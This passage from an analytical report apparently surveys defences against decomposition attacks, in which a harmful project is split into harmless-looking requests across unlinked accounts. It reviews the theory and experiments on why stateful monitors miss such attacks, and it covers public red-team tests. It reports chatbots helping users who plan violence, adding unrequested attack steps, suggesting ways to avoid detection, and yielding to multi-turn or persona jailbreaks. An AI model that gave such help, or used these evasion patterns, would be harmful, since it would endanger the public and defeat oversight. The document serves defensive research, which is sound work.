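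where the limit uses whichever forbidden question and attacker make the sum smallest. A brewer who asks about yeast has little to fear from this, because someone who knew everything about the covert plant would still know nothing about yeast. A ventilation question is more awkward. If a full plan of the covert plant would already settle it, the middle term shrinks towards zero and the honest user may have to go without a proper answer.

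How much this matters in practice depends on what the company forbids. If the forbidden question is how to make the product, an answer about air flow leaks almost nothing, because it doesn't change anyone's confidence about how to make it. The same answer leaks more if the forbidden question is how to set up the whole plant. The service also can't see what a user already knows, so it has to allow for a planner who lacks only this one answer. Glukhov and colleagues measured leakage for particular attacks and did not try to estimate the worst case for any chatbot in use. Their theorem shows that guaranteeing a limit on leakage makes a chatbot less useful, but companies still don't know how much less.

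The approach comes from research on privacy. Organisations used to protect personal data by deleting names, until researchers showed that combinations of the remaining details could still identify people. Differential privacy, the best-known remedy, adds a controlled amount of noise to published results so that no single person's data changes them much. This works for a census because its users want totals, but the owner wants the right figure for one room, and a noisy answer could get one of his employees hurt.

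The promise also covers only a fixed number of questions. To keep it, the service has to count each person's questions, and someone with two accounts can ask twice as many.

### Two worlds with the same record

A stateful safeguard that saw all of one attacker's requests together could stop him before he had every part he needed. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University ask, in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, what the safeguard can still do if the service cannot link the attacker's requests to one another.

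Their ideal defender has unlimited computing power, remembers every request, and knows which requests visibly come from the same user. It also knows exactly which part of which harmful project each answer would supply. The only thing it doesn't know is who will put the answers together after they leave the service.

Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a three-part project. The accounts could belong to one person who combines the answers, or to three strangers with unrelated jobs. If the requests, their order, the accounts and the times are identical in both cases, the defender has the same information at every step and makes the same decisions. This holds even if it decides partly by chance, since the same random draws lead to the same choices. The defender must therefore either let the project through in the first case or block at least one innocent stranger in the second.

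The service can't tell the two worlds apart by studying its traffic more closely. It could read draft answers before sending them, inspect the model's internal activity or retrain the model on what it has seen, but all of this derives from the same record and would give the same result in both worlds. It needs evidence from outside the record, such as a verified identity or a trustworthy log of what the user did with the answer. Sun and colleagues' limit applies even to a defender with unlimited computing time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves a different kind of limit, which depends on the filter's speed. Under a cryptographic assumption, a prompt filter much faster than the model it guards can't always detect harmful prompts.

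The argument rules out certainty, but a defender can still catch people without it, as a bank's fraud team does. Three accounts that appeared in the same hour and never asked about anything else might well belong to one person, and the ideal defender can use clues like that. How much they help in practice depends on how often ordinary users leave the same clues. Sun and colleagues' main theorem covers the hardest case, in which the clues don't help at all.

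### How many ordinary users one block costs

Call an ordinary request "matched" if its answer supplies the same part as one of the attacker's requests. In the hardest case, the attacker's request for a part sits among the matched ones, and nothing the defender can see makes any of them more likely than the others to be his. The lowest attack success rate that any defender can then reach is

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

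B is the average number of matched ordinary requests that the defender blocks during one attack. D is the number it would have to block to stop the attack for certain. D equals the number of ordinary requests for the part that the fewest ordinary users ask for. If the defender is guarding several projects at once, D is the sum of these counts across the projects.

The formula follows from the defender's inability to tell the attacker from ordinary users. If 20 ordinary users ask for a part and the defender blocks the attacker's request with probability 0.1, it will also block each of the 20 with probability 0.1, or two of them on average. Because the attacker needs every part, the defender can block fewer ordinary users by concentrating on the part they request least. Its best strategy is to decide at random, once for the whole attack, whether to block everyone who asks for that part, with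 probability B/D, or to block no one.

Suppose a project needs five parts and 20 ordinary users ask for each, making 100 ordinary requests. To stop the project entirely, the company has to block all 20 requests for one of the parts, or 20 percent of the ordinary requests, so D is 20. If the company will accept false blocks on only 1 percent, B is 1 and the attacker still succeeds 1 − 1/20 = 95 percent of the time.

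The defender does much better when ordinary users rarely ask for one of the parts. If only two ordinary users ask for the fifth part, while 20 still ask for each of the others, D falls to 2, and full protection requires refusing 2 of 82 ordinary requests, or 2.4 percent. Limiting refusals to 1 percent of ordinary requests (B = 0.82) now brings attack success down to 59 percent. If no ordinary user needs the fifth part, the defender can block it without refusing any ordinary user.

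Refusal training and filters that target the forbidden product already turn away few lawful users, because few of them ask how to make it. Many lawful firms ask about choosing a site and scheduling shifts, so blocking those questions would deny help to far more lawful users.

Besides the attacker's perfect disguise, the theorem assumes that he fixes all his requests in advance, makes one attempt at each part, and can't get a part anywhere else. It also assumes that no request counts towards two different projects and that the defender knows which part of each project is rarest. Assuming that the attacker has no other source favours the defender, since blocking advice he could find in a handbook would cause just as many false blocks and might stop nobody. Assuming that no request serves two projects favours the attacker, since one block could disrupt several projects if they shared a part.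 Allowing repeated attempts makes the result worse for the defender.

The theorem also assumes that the defender can only release an answer or block it. A service using safe-completion training can instead answer but leave out the working details. That might withhold part of what the attacker needs and still be of some use to ordinary users, though it wouldn't help the owner, who needs a fan of the right size.

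### The experiment

Sun and colleagues then tested the theory on traffic they built. They started with 500 synthetic programming tasks in computer security and ran them only in an isolated environment. They kept a task if two commercial models refused the whole task, a weaker model without refusal training failed to complete it, and the answers to separate harmless requests worked when combined. As in DecompBench, the weaker model was screened only on the whole task, so it might have managed some of the parts without help.

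For 91 of the tasks, the researchers could produce at least ten matched requests for every part. Together, these tasks have 365 parts and 11,393 matched requests. The researchers ran the code from each answer to confirm that the matched request supplied the same part as the attacker's request.

They first checked the formula on a balanced version of the data, with one matched request per part. Stopping every task then means blocking one request per task, or 91 out of 365 (24.93 percent). That is higher than the 20 percent in the five-part example because these tasks have about four parts each. Ten times as many ordinary users would mean ten times as many false blocks but the same percentage. The 11,393 actual matched requests are unevenly spread, so the defender can block each task's rarest part, which lowers the share of requests blocked to 17.54 percent. That share would fall to about 13.4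 percent if tasks shared 80 percent of their parts.

The researchers then compared ten policies. One was no defence, two judged each request alone, and six also used earlier requests. The tenth had an exact list of which part each request supplies, which no real service has. An acceptable policy could block at most 1 percent of matched requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated requests from public chat logs. The table gives the results for one attempt per part on 21 tasks reserved for the final test. All ten policies stayed within the 0.5 percent cap on unrelated requests.

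| Policy | Attack success (%) | Matched requests blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 0 |
| Four policies that blocked no matched requests | 100 | 0 |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.6 | 0.64 |
| Word patterns in the current request | 94.6 | 1.32 |
| Language model that compares requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4 | 1.38 |
| Count of parts released, recognised by similarity | 93.9 | 1.42 |
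| Count of parts released, with the exact list | 0 | 22.34 |

Of the policies that stayed within both caps, only the running summary reduced attack success, and by less than 3 percentage points. The privileged policy stopped every attack by keeping one count for all users and blocking any request that would complete a task. Its false blocks exceeded the theoretical minimum of about 17 percent for the same requests, because it had to decide on each request before seeing the later ones. When it instead kept a separate count for each recognisable user, every attack spread across unlinked identities succeeded. On a second set of tasks, from groups that none of the defences had seen in training, the policies within both caps left attack success at 99 percent or more. Another policy cut it to 2.5 percent but blocked 65 percent of the matched requests.

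Five of the eight scoring methods behind the policies could tell a request for one of the 365 parts from unrelated traffic almost perfectly. Given a random request of each kind, they ranked the pair correctly about 97 to 99 percent of the time, so misreading the requests was not why the policies failed. The methods did about as well as a coin toss at telling the attackers' original requests from the matched ones. Several had seemed to do better until the researchers deleted an identical 162-character opening that their own software had put on every matched request.

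The experiment can't show how well real attackers blend in, because its design fixes that in advance. For each part, the researchers treated each request in turn as the attacker's, without changing anything a policy could see, so no policy could have reliably picked out the attacker. Sun and colleagues defend the design by arguing that the same words can come from an attacker or an ordinary user, and that an attacker can choose his wording. That is reasonable as a worst case. Testing it against real behaviour would require data on who later combines a chatbot's answers, which public collections of chats don't record.

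The success rates in the table, including the 100 percent without a defence, apply only to tasks that the researchers already knew would work. Of the 491 tasks that went through the full screening, 262 passed. Almost half of the split projects failed without any safeguard, because an answer didn't work or the pieces didn't fit together. Programming also suits this kind of test because a computer can check the finished product in seconds, while nobody can check a set of answers about a plant that quickly.

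### When ordinary users are easy to recognise

The 17 and 25 percent figures are shares of matched requests, which may be a tiny part of a chatbot's traffic. In one of the simulated mixtures, they made up 0.061 percent of ordinary requests. Blocking a quarter of them, as the privileged policy did on the second set of tasks, would affect about 16 in every 100,000 ordinary requests. Sun and colleagues object to this way of counting because adding unrelated traffic makes any defence look less harmful without reducing the number of people it blocks. They are right that the burden would fall on a few trades. A company might still accept that burden to prevent a mass-casualty weapon, but blocking questions about ventilation or staffing would be much harder to justify, because they come from every kind of business.

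The number of false blocks also depends on how familiar the ordinary users are. Suppose the people who ask for a certain part form a stable group that the service has seen many times, while the attacker is a stranger. The defender can let the group through and block newcomers who ask for that part. Most false blocks then happen early, before the defender has learned to recognise the group. With groups like this in Sun and colleagues' data, complete protection against a single attempt meant wrongly blocking about 0.80 percent of matched requests, which is within the 1 percent cap. When every ordinary user looked as new as the attacker, the figure was 17.54 percent.

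Most groupings fall between the two. The researchers drew 800 groupings of the ordinary users at random and allowed the defender to block 1 percent of matched requests. The median attack success rate was 80 percent, and nine in ten groupings gave a rate between 36 and 91 percent. The researchers don't claim that these groupings resemble the users of a real chatbot, so the range shows only how much the success rate depends on how users are grouped, which outsiders don't know.

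For the plant, the familiar group would be engineering firms that ask about ventilation every week from accounts they have held for years. The owner of the small firm, however, is planning his first unit and has never asked such a question, so he looks just like the covert producer to the service. A defence based on familiarity would turn him away unless he could prove who he was in some other way. An institutional review like the one OpenAI offers to laboratories would supply that proof, but a business with four employees may find it hard to pass.

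## Tests of safeguards that look across many requests

The limits that Sun and colleagues proved apply to an attacker whose requests the service can't connect. An attacker who asks everything in one conversation, or from one account, leaves a record that the company can read in full. Researchers have built safeguards that check anything from a single conversation to the traffic of every account, and have measured how many attacks each one catches and how many innocent people it flags.

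Recall is the share of attacks that a safeguard catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations or users that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct, and it falls as attackers become rarer. For example, a hypothetical service has a million users, 100 of whom are attackers. Its monitor catches 90 of the attackers but also flags 1 percent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. A company could use such a monitor to choose accounts for closer review, but it could hardly block people because of a flag alone.

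### Reading a whole conversation

A cheap way to monitor a conversation is to score each message for harm and keep a running total. In the standard method, called CUSUM, the total changes with each message:

new total = max(0, old total + score of this message − allowance)

The allowance is slightly above a harmless message's usual score, so the total stays near zero during ordinary conversation. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. This works if the messages in an attack score slightly higher than normal ones, because the small differences add up.

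*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor of this kind on jailbreaks, including role-play attacks in which each message is polite and harmless on its own. The monitor caught 306 of 2,526 successful attacks (12.1 percent) and raised a false alarm in 523 of 3,474 clean conversations (15.1 percent). An alarm was slightly less likely in a successful attack than in a clean conversation. The covert producer's questions about air flow would probably add nothing to the total either, however many he asked.

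A language model that reads all the messages together does much better. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, used GPT-4.1 mini to monitor AI agents working on hacking exercises. When all the parts of a split task were in one conversation, the monitor caught nearly every attack, and on average it did so while the attacker was still gaining access. When the parts went to separate accounts, it caught only about a fifth of the attacks, and the attacker could complete almost the whole break-in before being caught. With the false-positive rate used for the single-conversation results, the monitor would wrongly flag about 5 percent of harmless sessions, or 50,000 in every million.

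Seeing earlier messages also helps the chatbot itself resist attacks. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same split tasks in three ways. Attacks succeeded 18.7 percent of the time when one prompt contained every part, 26 percent when the parts came one after another in the same conversation, and 37.4 percent when each part went to a new session. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 showed no meaningful rise, and the tasks covered only phishing and one improvised weapon, so the averages may not hold for other models or tasks.

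An earlier monitor, by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, judges each request along with what came before it. Sun and colleagues adapted it as their "running summary" policy, which did little against unlinked identities. They note, however, that the original worked well when it could see the whole history.

How much a monitor slows a chatbot depends on whether it can reuse work the chatbot has already done. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the model's internal activity as it writes, which made answers to single prompts take 2.3 percent longer. Three separate guard models added 79 to 217 percent. The answers were at most 64 tokens (word fragments) long and came from a small model, so the percentages would differ on a commercial service. If a monitor checks the answer as well as the question, the service must also either hold the text back until the check is finished or show the user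 an opening that it can't take back.

### Keeping a record of one user

Starting a new chat resets any monitor that tracks a single conversation, so the next step is to keep a record for each account. The obvious version stores the user's most recent requests, but ordinary questions soon push out the revealing ones. This can happen without the planner intending it, since he probably also asks the chatbot about recipes and his children's homework.

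Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested a safeguard that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious requests instead of the latest ones. A small classifier scores each request when it arrives. A language model then reads the 30 together, most suspicious first, and labels the user harmful or benign. If it labels the user harmful, the service denies all further requests. The company has to store only 30 requests per user and make one extra model call.

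In the test, the attackers' requests were parts of questions that safety-trained Claude models refused. The innocent users' requests were parts of questions from WMDP, an older benchmark whose questions the same models answer freely. Both groups therefore asked technical questions on similar subjects, which made them harder to tell apart than if the innocent users had wanted everyday help, such as with a cover letter. But a language model wrote all the requests, so the test doesn't show how the monitor would perform on real users' requests.

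The researchers reported the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. A standard safety classifier that judged requests one at a time scored 0.60, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. Giving the trained classifier the user's record raised its score only to 0.79. With the record, a much larger model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it was better at detecting what 30 requests had in common.

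Those scores still leave a lot of false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90 percent of attackers, and one in 100 of an attacker's requests harmful, 13 percent of the record's flags were correct. That was a large improvement on the 1.5 percent from judging requests singly, but about seven in eight flags were still wrong, so denying all further requests on this evidence would be hard to defend. The paper's table calls the remainder a false-positive rate, but every entry is one minus the precision, so the table doesn't show what share of innocent users the record would flag.

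Isak and Dressman's system, Magnet, records what a user has obtained rather than what he asked. For each kind of misuse, experts list the components that an attacker needs. After every session, a language model reads the chatbot's answers and marks the components they supplied. Magnet then combines the sessions:

inventory = session 1 OR session 2 OR session 3 ...

Here, OR means that a component counts as obtained if any session supplied it. Getting it twice adds nothing, and harmless sessions don't lower the result. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of any list.

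On 336 test cases, judging each session separately caught 44.6 percent of attacks. Keeping a record of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72 percent, and Magnet caught 75 percent. All three had a precision of around 95 percent, much higher than in Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' test, probably because this test set was balanced between attacks and harmless cases and many of the harmless cases were general ChatGPT conversations. Magnet's 3-point lead over the record is too small to mean much with 336 cases. But when the researchers flooded a user's history with 25 copies of one session, the share of attacks caught fell less for Magnet, from 73 to 66 percent, than for the record, from 59 to 43 percent.

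Magnet ignores the user's stated purpose because a user can lie about it. That is sensible for phishing, where the finished components are incriminating. For the plant, an expert's list would include a site, ventilation and a staffing plan, and the owner of the small firm would ask for the same things as the covert producer. The list could distinguish them only if it included a component that lawful firms rarely need. Magnet also can't detect a kind of misuse unless an expert has written a list for it.

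Outsiders have little evidence on how companies use such records. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 ChatGPT sessions that repeatedly set off copyright blocks. The account received no warning, and each new session began with the same level of scrutiny. This is weak evidence about dangerous technical help, since OpenAI may treat copyright more leniently and may review accounts over longer periods.

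### Searching earlier sessions for related requests

A record of only the most suspicious requests can miss projects like the plant. It ranks each request by how bad it looks alone, so it may discard a harmless-looking one that would be revealing beside the others. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, search for related requests instead. Their system compares each new request with stored requests from earlier sessions and retrieves the closest few. A language model then infers what task the grouped requests probably serve and labels it harmful or benign.

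Ordinary search software looks for similar wording or topics, so it can miss requests that belong to the same project. Someone building a robot, for example, might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration, which share little vocabulary. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small search model on pairs of requests from the same project, so that it learned to treat such requests as similar. On reworded requests, its top ten results contained 64.9 percent of the other parts of the project, compared with 58.8 percent for the best standard search model, which was more than 25 times larger.

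The table shows what share of harmful requests four language models caught when they read the search results. The "five true parts" column shows the share they caught when the researchers skipped the search and gave them five parts of the same project directly.

| Model that judges the group | Recall with one search result (%) | Recall with five search results (%) | Recall with five true parts (%) | Precision with five search results (%) |
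|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.1 | 74.1 | 76.8 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.8 | 58.5 | 62.3 | 95.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 91.2 |

Retrieving five search results instead of one raised recall by 18 to 27 percentage points. But even with five parts that certainly belonged together, the models missed 22 to 38 percent of harmful requests, so a perfect search would improve the results by only a few points. The larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller ones because it was less likely to label a group harmful. Sun and colleagues found a similar difficulty when they used a language model to judge whether a small set of requests completed a harmful task. To catch every set that did, they had to accept false alarms on 48.3 percent of the others.

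The precision figures come from a test in which harmful projects were far more common than on a public service, so precision would be much lower in real use. Among 50,000 real requests to ChatGPT, the search's top result still came from the right project 95.7 percent of the time. Adding five similar-looking requests from other projects for each test request cut this to 77.2 percent. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models compared were right for 51 to 62 percent of harmful requests and 88 to 96 percent of benign ones.

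A modest number of similar requests is therefore a bigger problem than a large volume of unrelated traffic. This makes the plant harder to detect, because a real service receives many ventilation questions from lawful businesses. The search could miss the covert producer's other questions, or it could combine unrelated requests into an apparent plot. Liao and colleagues warn about this second error and present their method as a way to choose cases for review.

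### Grouping requests from many accounts

The broadest safeguards look across all accounts at once. Comparing each new request with every earlier one would be too slow, so Brown, Bhargav and colleagues sort requests into groups as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the conversation into a list of numbers and compares it with the average of each existing group. The request joins a group if it is close enough to that group's average, and otherwise starts a new one. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations, whichever accounts they came from.

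A second language model reads the evidence only if the new request looks suspicious by itself or the group contains several moderately suspicious conversations. It then allows or refuses the request. About 99 percent of requests never reach this stage and go through with almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid 50 split hacking tasks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. Their system detected the attacks about 30 percent earlier than the ordinary monitor, before the most harmful stages, and balanced missed attacks against false alarms better. Testers who knew exactly how the system worked then spent two months attacking it. Their work led to improvements and showed that the system also catches conventional jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variants of the same prompt in different accounts. But the system's advantage narrowed as the researchers added harmless traffic,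 and a commercial service has far more traffic than this simulation.

The choice of harmless traffic also made the monitor's task easier. The traffic came from software projects and web tasks, while the test's policy forbade every hacking exercise, so the monitor mainly had to tell hacking from other work. Sun and colleagues adapted the monitor's design for an experiment in which innocent users ask for exactly what the attacker needs. The adapted version was one of the four policies that stopped no attacks.

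Attackers can also try again after being blocked. Under favourable conditions, one of Sun and colleagues' policies stopped every attack when the attacker had only one attempt at each part. With one retry, attack success averaged 98.9 percent. A test that allows only one attempt can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it would be in use.

Computing power probably doesn't limit this approach. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a monitor for a related problem, groups of accounts that together copy a company's model. The monitor reduces each account's requests to a topic profile and looks for a group whose profiles differ from normal traffic in the same direction. Processing a week of traffic took about 0.2 seconds on one older graphics processor. A weekly check comes too late for a company to withhold an answer, but it could help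 the company decide which accounts to investigate.

### Checking who is asking

Sun and colleagues also tested a reference defence that had information on which accounts were pooling their answers. It stopped every attack with no false blocks. No company has that information, but identity checks can supply some of it by making it harder for one person to pose as several people.

Such a check might use an identity document, a payment card or the characteristics of a device to decide which accounts belong to the same person, so that the service can keep one record for all of them. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that changing accounts already takes an attacker time and money, and can itself look unusual. They suggest that chatbot companies could draw on the rules that make banks verify their customers. Isak and Dressman propose linking accounts by payment method, device or network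 address, but leave open which of these would work against attackers who adapt. None of these methods would detect two people with genuine identities who each ask half the questions.

Trusted access instead uses identity to decide whose safeguards to relax. OpenAI's institutional review for biology and cybersecurity work and Anthropic's filter exemptions for life sciences staff both relax them for people whose employer the company has vetted. This catches no attackers directly, but strict blocking harms fewer people once most lawful users have another way in. In Sun and colleagues' example, 20 ordinary users ask for the same part of a project. If 18 of them have trusted access, the company can block everyone else who asks for that part and wrongly block only two people instead of 20. However, the company then relies on those 18 people and their employers not to misuse the access or pass on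 the answers.

Vetting users is practical for a dangerous laboratory technique, because its lawful users belong to a small profession with recognisable institutions. It is impractical for ventilation or shift patterns, because no chatbot company could vet every business that asks about them. A light check that the owner's firm exists would be easier for him to pass than a laboratory-style review and would at least give the chatbot company someone to hold responsible, although the covert producer can register a firm too.

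An attacker can also divide questions among several companies, so that each sees only part of the project. Companies could limit this by telling one another about accounts they have banned and the payment details behind them. But if most flags are wrong, as they were in Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' test, an innocent user flagged by one company could lose access to all of them. Sharing would be easier to justify for cases that a human investigator has confirmed.

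Privacy is the main objection to all of these safeguards. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their method would require a company to keep and search sensitive conversations across sessions, which raises problems of consent, storage and access. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and tying those conversations to a verified name makes a leak or a court order far more damaging. Sun and colleagues mention one possible answer, privacy-preserving credentials, which would let users prove they have passed a check without revealing who they are. A company can also limit what it keeps, since Magnet needs only a list of components and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues' record holds 30 requests. Neither measure removes the objection, because a system must still read every conversation to determine what to discard.

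### Models that nobody monitors

All these defences depend on the attacker using a monitored service instead of running an open-weight model privately. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues note that a modest amount of extra training can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

Their benchmark gives some idea of how often a downloadable model would be good enough by itself. The researchers tested downloadable models on 50 multiple-choice biology questions, both alone and with GPT-5's help on harmless-looking parts of each question. Alone, the small model Qwen2.5-7B did little better than guessing, but it reached about 50 percent with help. The larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 68 percent alone and 78 percent with help. Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent with or without help.

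The last result probably overstates the downloadable model's ability, because the researchers had no independent answer key and kept only questions on which three models agreed, one of them from the Qwen3 family. But Qwen2.5-72B, which did not have this advantage, also gained far less from GPT-5 than the small model did. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped more, adding 20 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 12 for Qwen3-235B. The test had only fifty multiple-choice questions, so it is weak evidence of how much these models would contribute to a real project.

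Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give several reasons why monitoring would remain useful even if downloadable models caught up with monitored ones. A company may run the same model 100 times faster than an attacker can at home, which matters for work that takes many attempts. It may also connect the model to tools and data that the attacker doesn't have. A monitored model that is weaker overall can still be better at some part of the job, such as long chains of reasoning.

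These replies are most convincing for projects that even the best models can barely handle. Planning the plant is mostly standard engineering, so the covert producer doesn't need the fastest service or the most capable model. He might still prefer a commercial chatbot because it is convenient and makes fewer mistakes. If monitoring made that choice risky, he could have the whole conversation with a model running on a computer in his office, and no company would have a record to search.

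## Red-team tests of chatbots in public use

A covert producer who instead uses a commercial chatbot still faces its safeguards. Between late 2025 and the autumn of 2026, campaigners, biologists and security companies tried to get dangerous help from public chatbots and models. These tests are closer to real use than a fixed benchmark is, but they vary widely in how hard the testers tried and how carefully anyone checked the answers.

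### Users who make their intentions plain

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. The researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and acted out 18 scenarios, including school shootings, assassinations and bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. They planted clues to bad intent, such as racist remarks and misogynist slang, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. They also asked for practical help, such as a map of a school or a place to buy a gun.

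The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that, on average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged the user in 12 percent of cases. Perplexity helped in every response, Meta AI in 97 percent and ChatGPT in 61 percent. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, reports 31 percent for Claude. Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases.

Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of its responses, which raises the average. If every chatbot faced the same number of tests, the other nine discouraged the user about 5 percent of the time. Claude's rates of helping and discouraging total more than 100 percent, so if they cover the same responses, it sometimes discouraged the user and helped him anyway.

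Much of the help was ordinary information, such as a school map or a list of gun shops, that is legal and easy to find. The signs of danger were in what the user had written elsewhere in the conversation. Most of the chatbots either failed to connect those signs with the question or answered despite them. The covert producer wouldn't leave such signs, so a chatbot that misses them in these tests is unlikely to guess why he is asking about air flow.

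OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since strengthened its safeguards. Google said the researchers had tested a model that no longer powers Gemini, and Meta said it had fixed the problem. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* describes the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are too few to rank chatbots with similar scores, but the gap between Claude and Perplexity is too large to be due to chance.

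In October 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, a London organisation, published a much larger test. It put 627 requests that a terrorist might make to 134 models, according to The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Eighty-one models gave a complete answer, another 51 gave useful advice, and only two passed, both provisionally. The number that pass depends on the pass mark, so this result alone doesn't show that almost no model has working safeguards. If one useful answer is enough to fail, a model that gives useful answers to 1 percent of requests has about a 0.2 percent chance of passing.

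The models gave a usable response just under 2 percent of the time when the user claimed to be a terrorist planning an atrocity, and 16.9 percent of the time when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. Many models' willingness to help evidently still depends on what users say about themselves, a weakness that OpenAI tried to reduce with safe-completion training.

In an earlier pilot of the same benchmark, almost a third of responses gave "meaningful uplift", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test*. The phrase describes the content of the responses, not a measured difference between people with and without a chatbot. Tech Against Terrorism has an interest in the result because it wants governments and companies to support independent benchmarks, including its own.

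### Transcripts from biologists

The CCDH and CNN researchers could tell whether a chatbot had helped, but they weren't weapons specialists. In April 2026, the New York Times reported on exchanges that biosecurity experts had collected, some while testing products for AI companies. According to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, the experts shared more than a dozen exchanges, including examples from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. SFist reports that the answers covered how to obtain and modify pathogens and use them in public places. In some cases the chatbots also suggested ways to avoid detection.

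David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, described a chatbot that added steps to a hypothetical attack unprompted. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the newspaper. Unlike the agents in DecompBench, a real planner has to work out what to ask. A chatbot that answers questions he hasn't thought of removes part of that difficulty.

The transcripts are hard to weigh as evidence. The experts chose which ones to share, so a dozen striking answers could have come from twenty attempts or two thousand. Some answers came only after the tester had used a known jailbreak. Relman wouldn't name the chatbot because he had signed a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders can't repeat his test. He said the company later added safeguards, which he found inadequate.

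Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm, though they acknowledged continuing risks. The experts disagree with the companies mainly about how much it helps to have public information gathered and explained. Such an answer might save a beginner months of reading, even if a specialist may learn nothing from it. But a beginner would be less able to notice a mistake, and at least one of the answers was not fully accurate. The questions came from specialists, who know which details to press for, so the transcripts don't establish what a beginner would have obtained.

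### Where the 88 percent comes from

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns and obtained information about biological weapons. They did this by gradually steering the conversation. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told the newspaper that no model can be completely protected from a user who is persistent enough. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI's internal tests had shown by 2024 that extended questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological guidance out of ChatGPT.

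The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* combined this report with an 88 percent success rate from a broader Cisco study published in May, which makes it look as if biological questions succeed 88 percent of the time on the worst model. In that study, *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI on many kinds of forbidden content, including hate speech, profanity and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. They give no separate rate for biological weapons.

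Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks in which the tester could adapt to earlier replies. The table shows the attack success rates for nine of the 15 models.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded (%) | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1 | 73.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0 | 43.5 |
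| Nova Micro | 64.9 | 30.9 |
| Nova Lite | 63.6 | 28.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1 | 7.9 |

GPT-5.4 failed about nine times as often in conversation as on single prompts, and Claude Opus 4.5 about five times as often. Conley and Chang conclude that testers who use single prompts can badly misjudge how a model holds up against someone who keeps trying, and the best models' low failure rates on single prompts look misleading.

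The Amazon models complicate this reading, because all three did much better in conversation. Persistence can't explain that, since someone with several turns could send the same single prompt first and do at least as well. The two tests must therefore have used requests or methods of different difficulty, which could also explain some of the rise for GPT-5.4 and Claude. To isolate the effect of persistence, the researchers would have had to pursue the same goals in both tests.

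Grok's results are easier to interpret because the tests differed only in whether its reasoning mode was on. Turning on this mode, in which the model works through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by almost 45 percentage points. A business that turned the mode off to save money might not know how much protection it was losing.

Success rates also varied widely by subject. Across all 15 models, attacks about murder succeeded 61.3 percent of the time, and those about bomb threats 3.7 percent, or two out of 54. Each model usually faced only five attacks per subject, too few for a reliable rate. Cisco's own system labelled the successes, and Conley and Chang did not recheck the labels. They also deliberately chose difficult prompts and tested the models alone, not finished products with content filters.

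Cisco sells AI security products, which customers have more reason to buy if models' own safeguards fail. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and Cisco discloses most of the report's limits. But the 88 percent figure doesn't measure the chance that a member of the public gets a working answer about a weapon.

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, has a similar interest in finding failures. In July 2026, it found a jailbreak for Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, two models from the Chinese company Moonshot. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the models would then discuss biological weapons and assassinations and offer further ideas of their own. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work. Adevărul's *Un model AI dezvoltat de o companie chineză a oferit cercetătorilor informații* reports that Mindgard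 told Moonshot on 27 July and published its findings on 12 September without the key details of the method.

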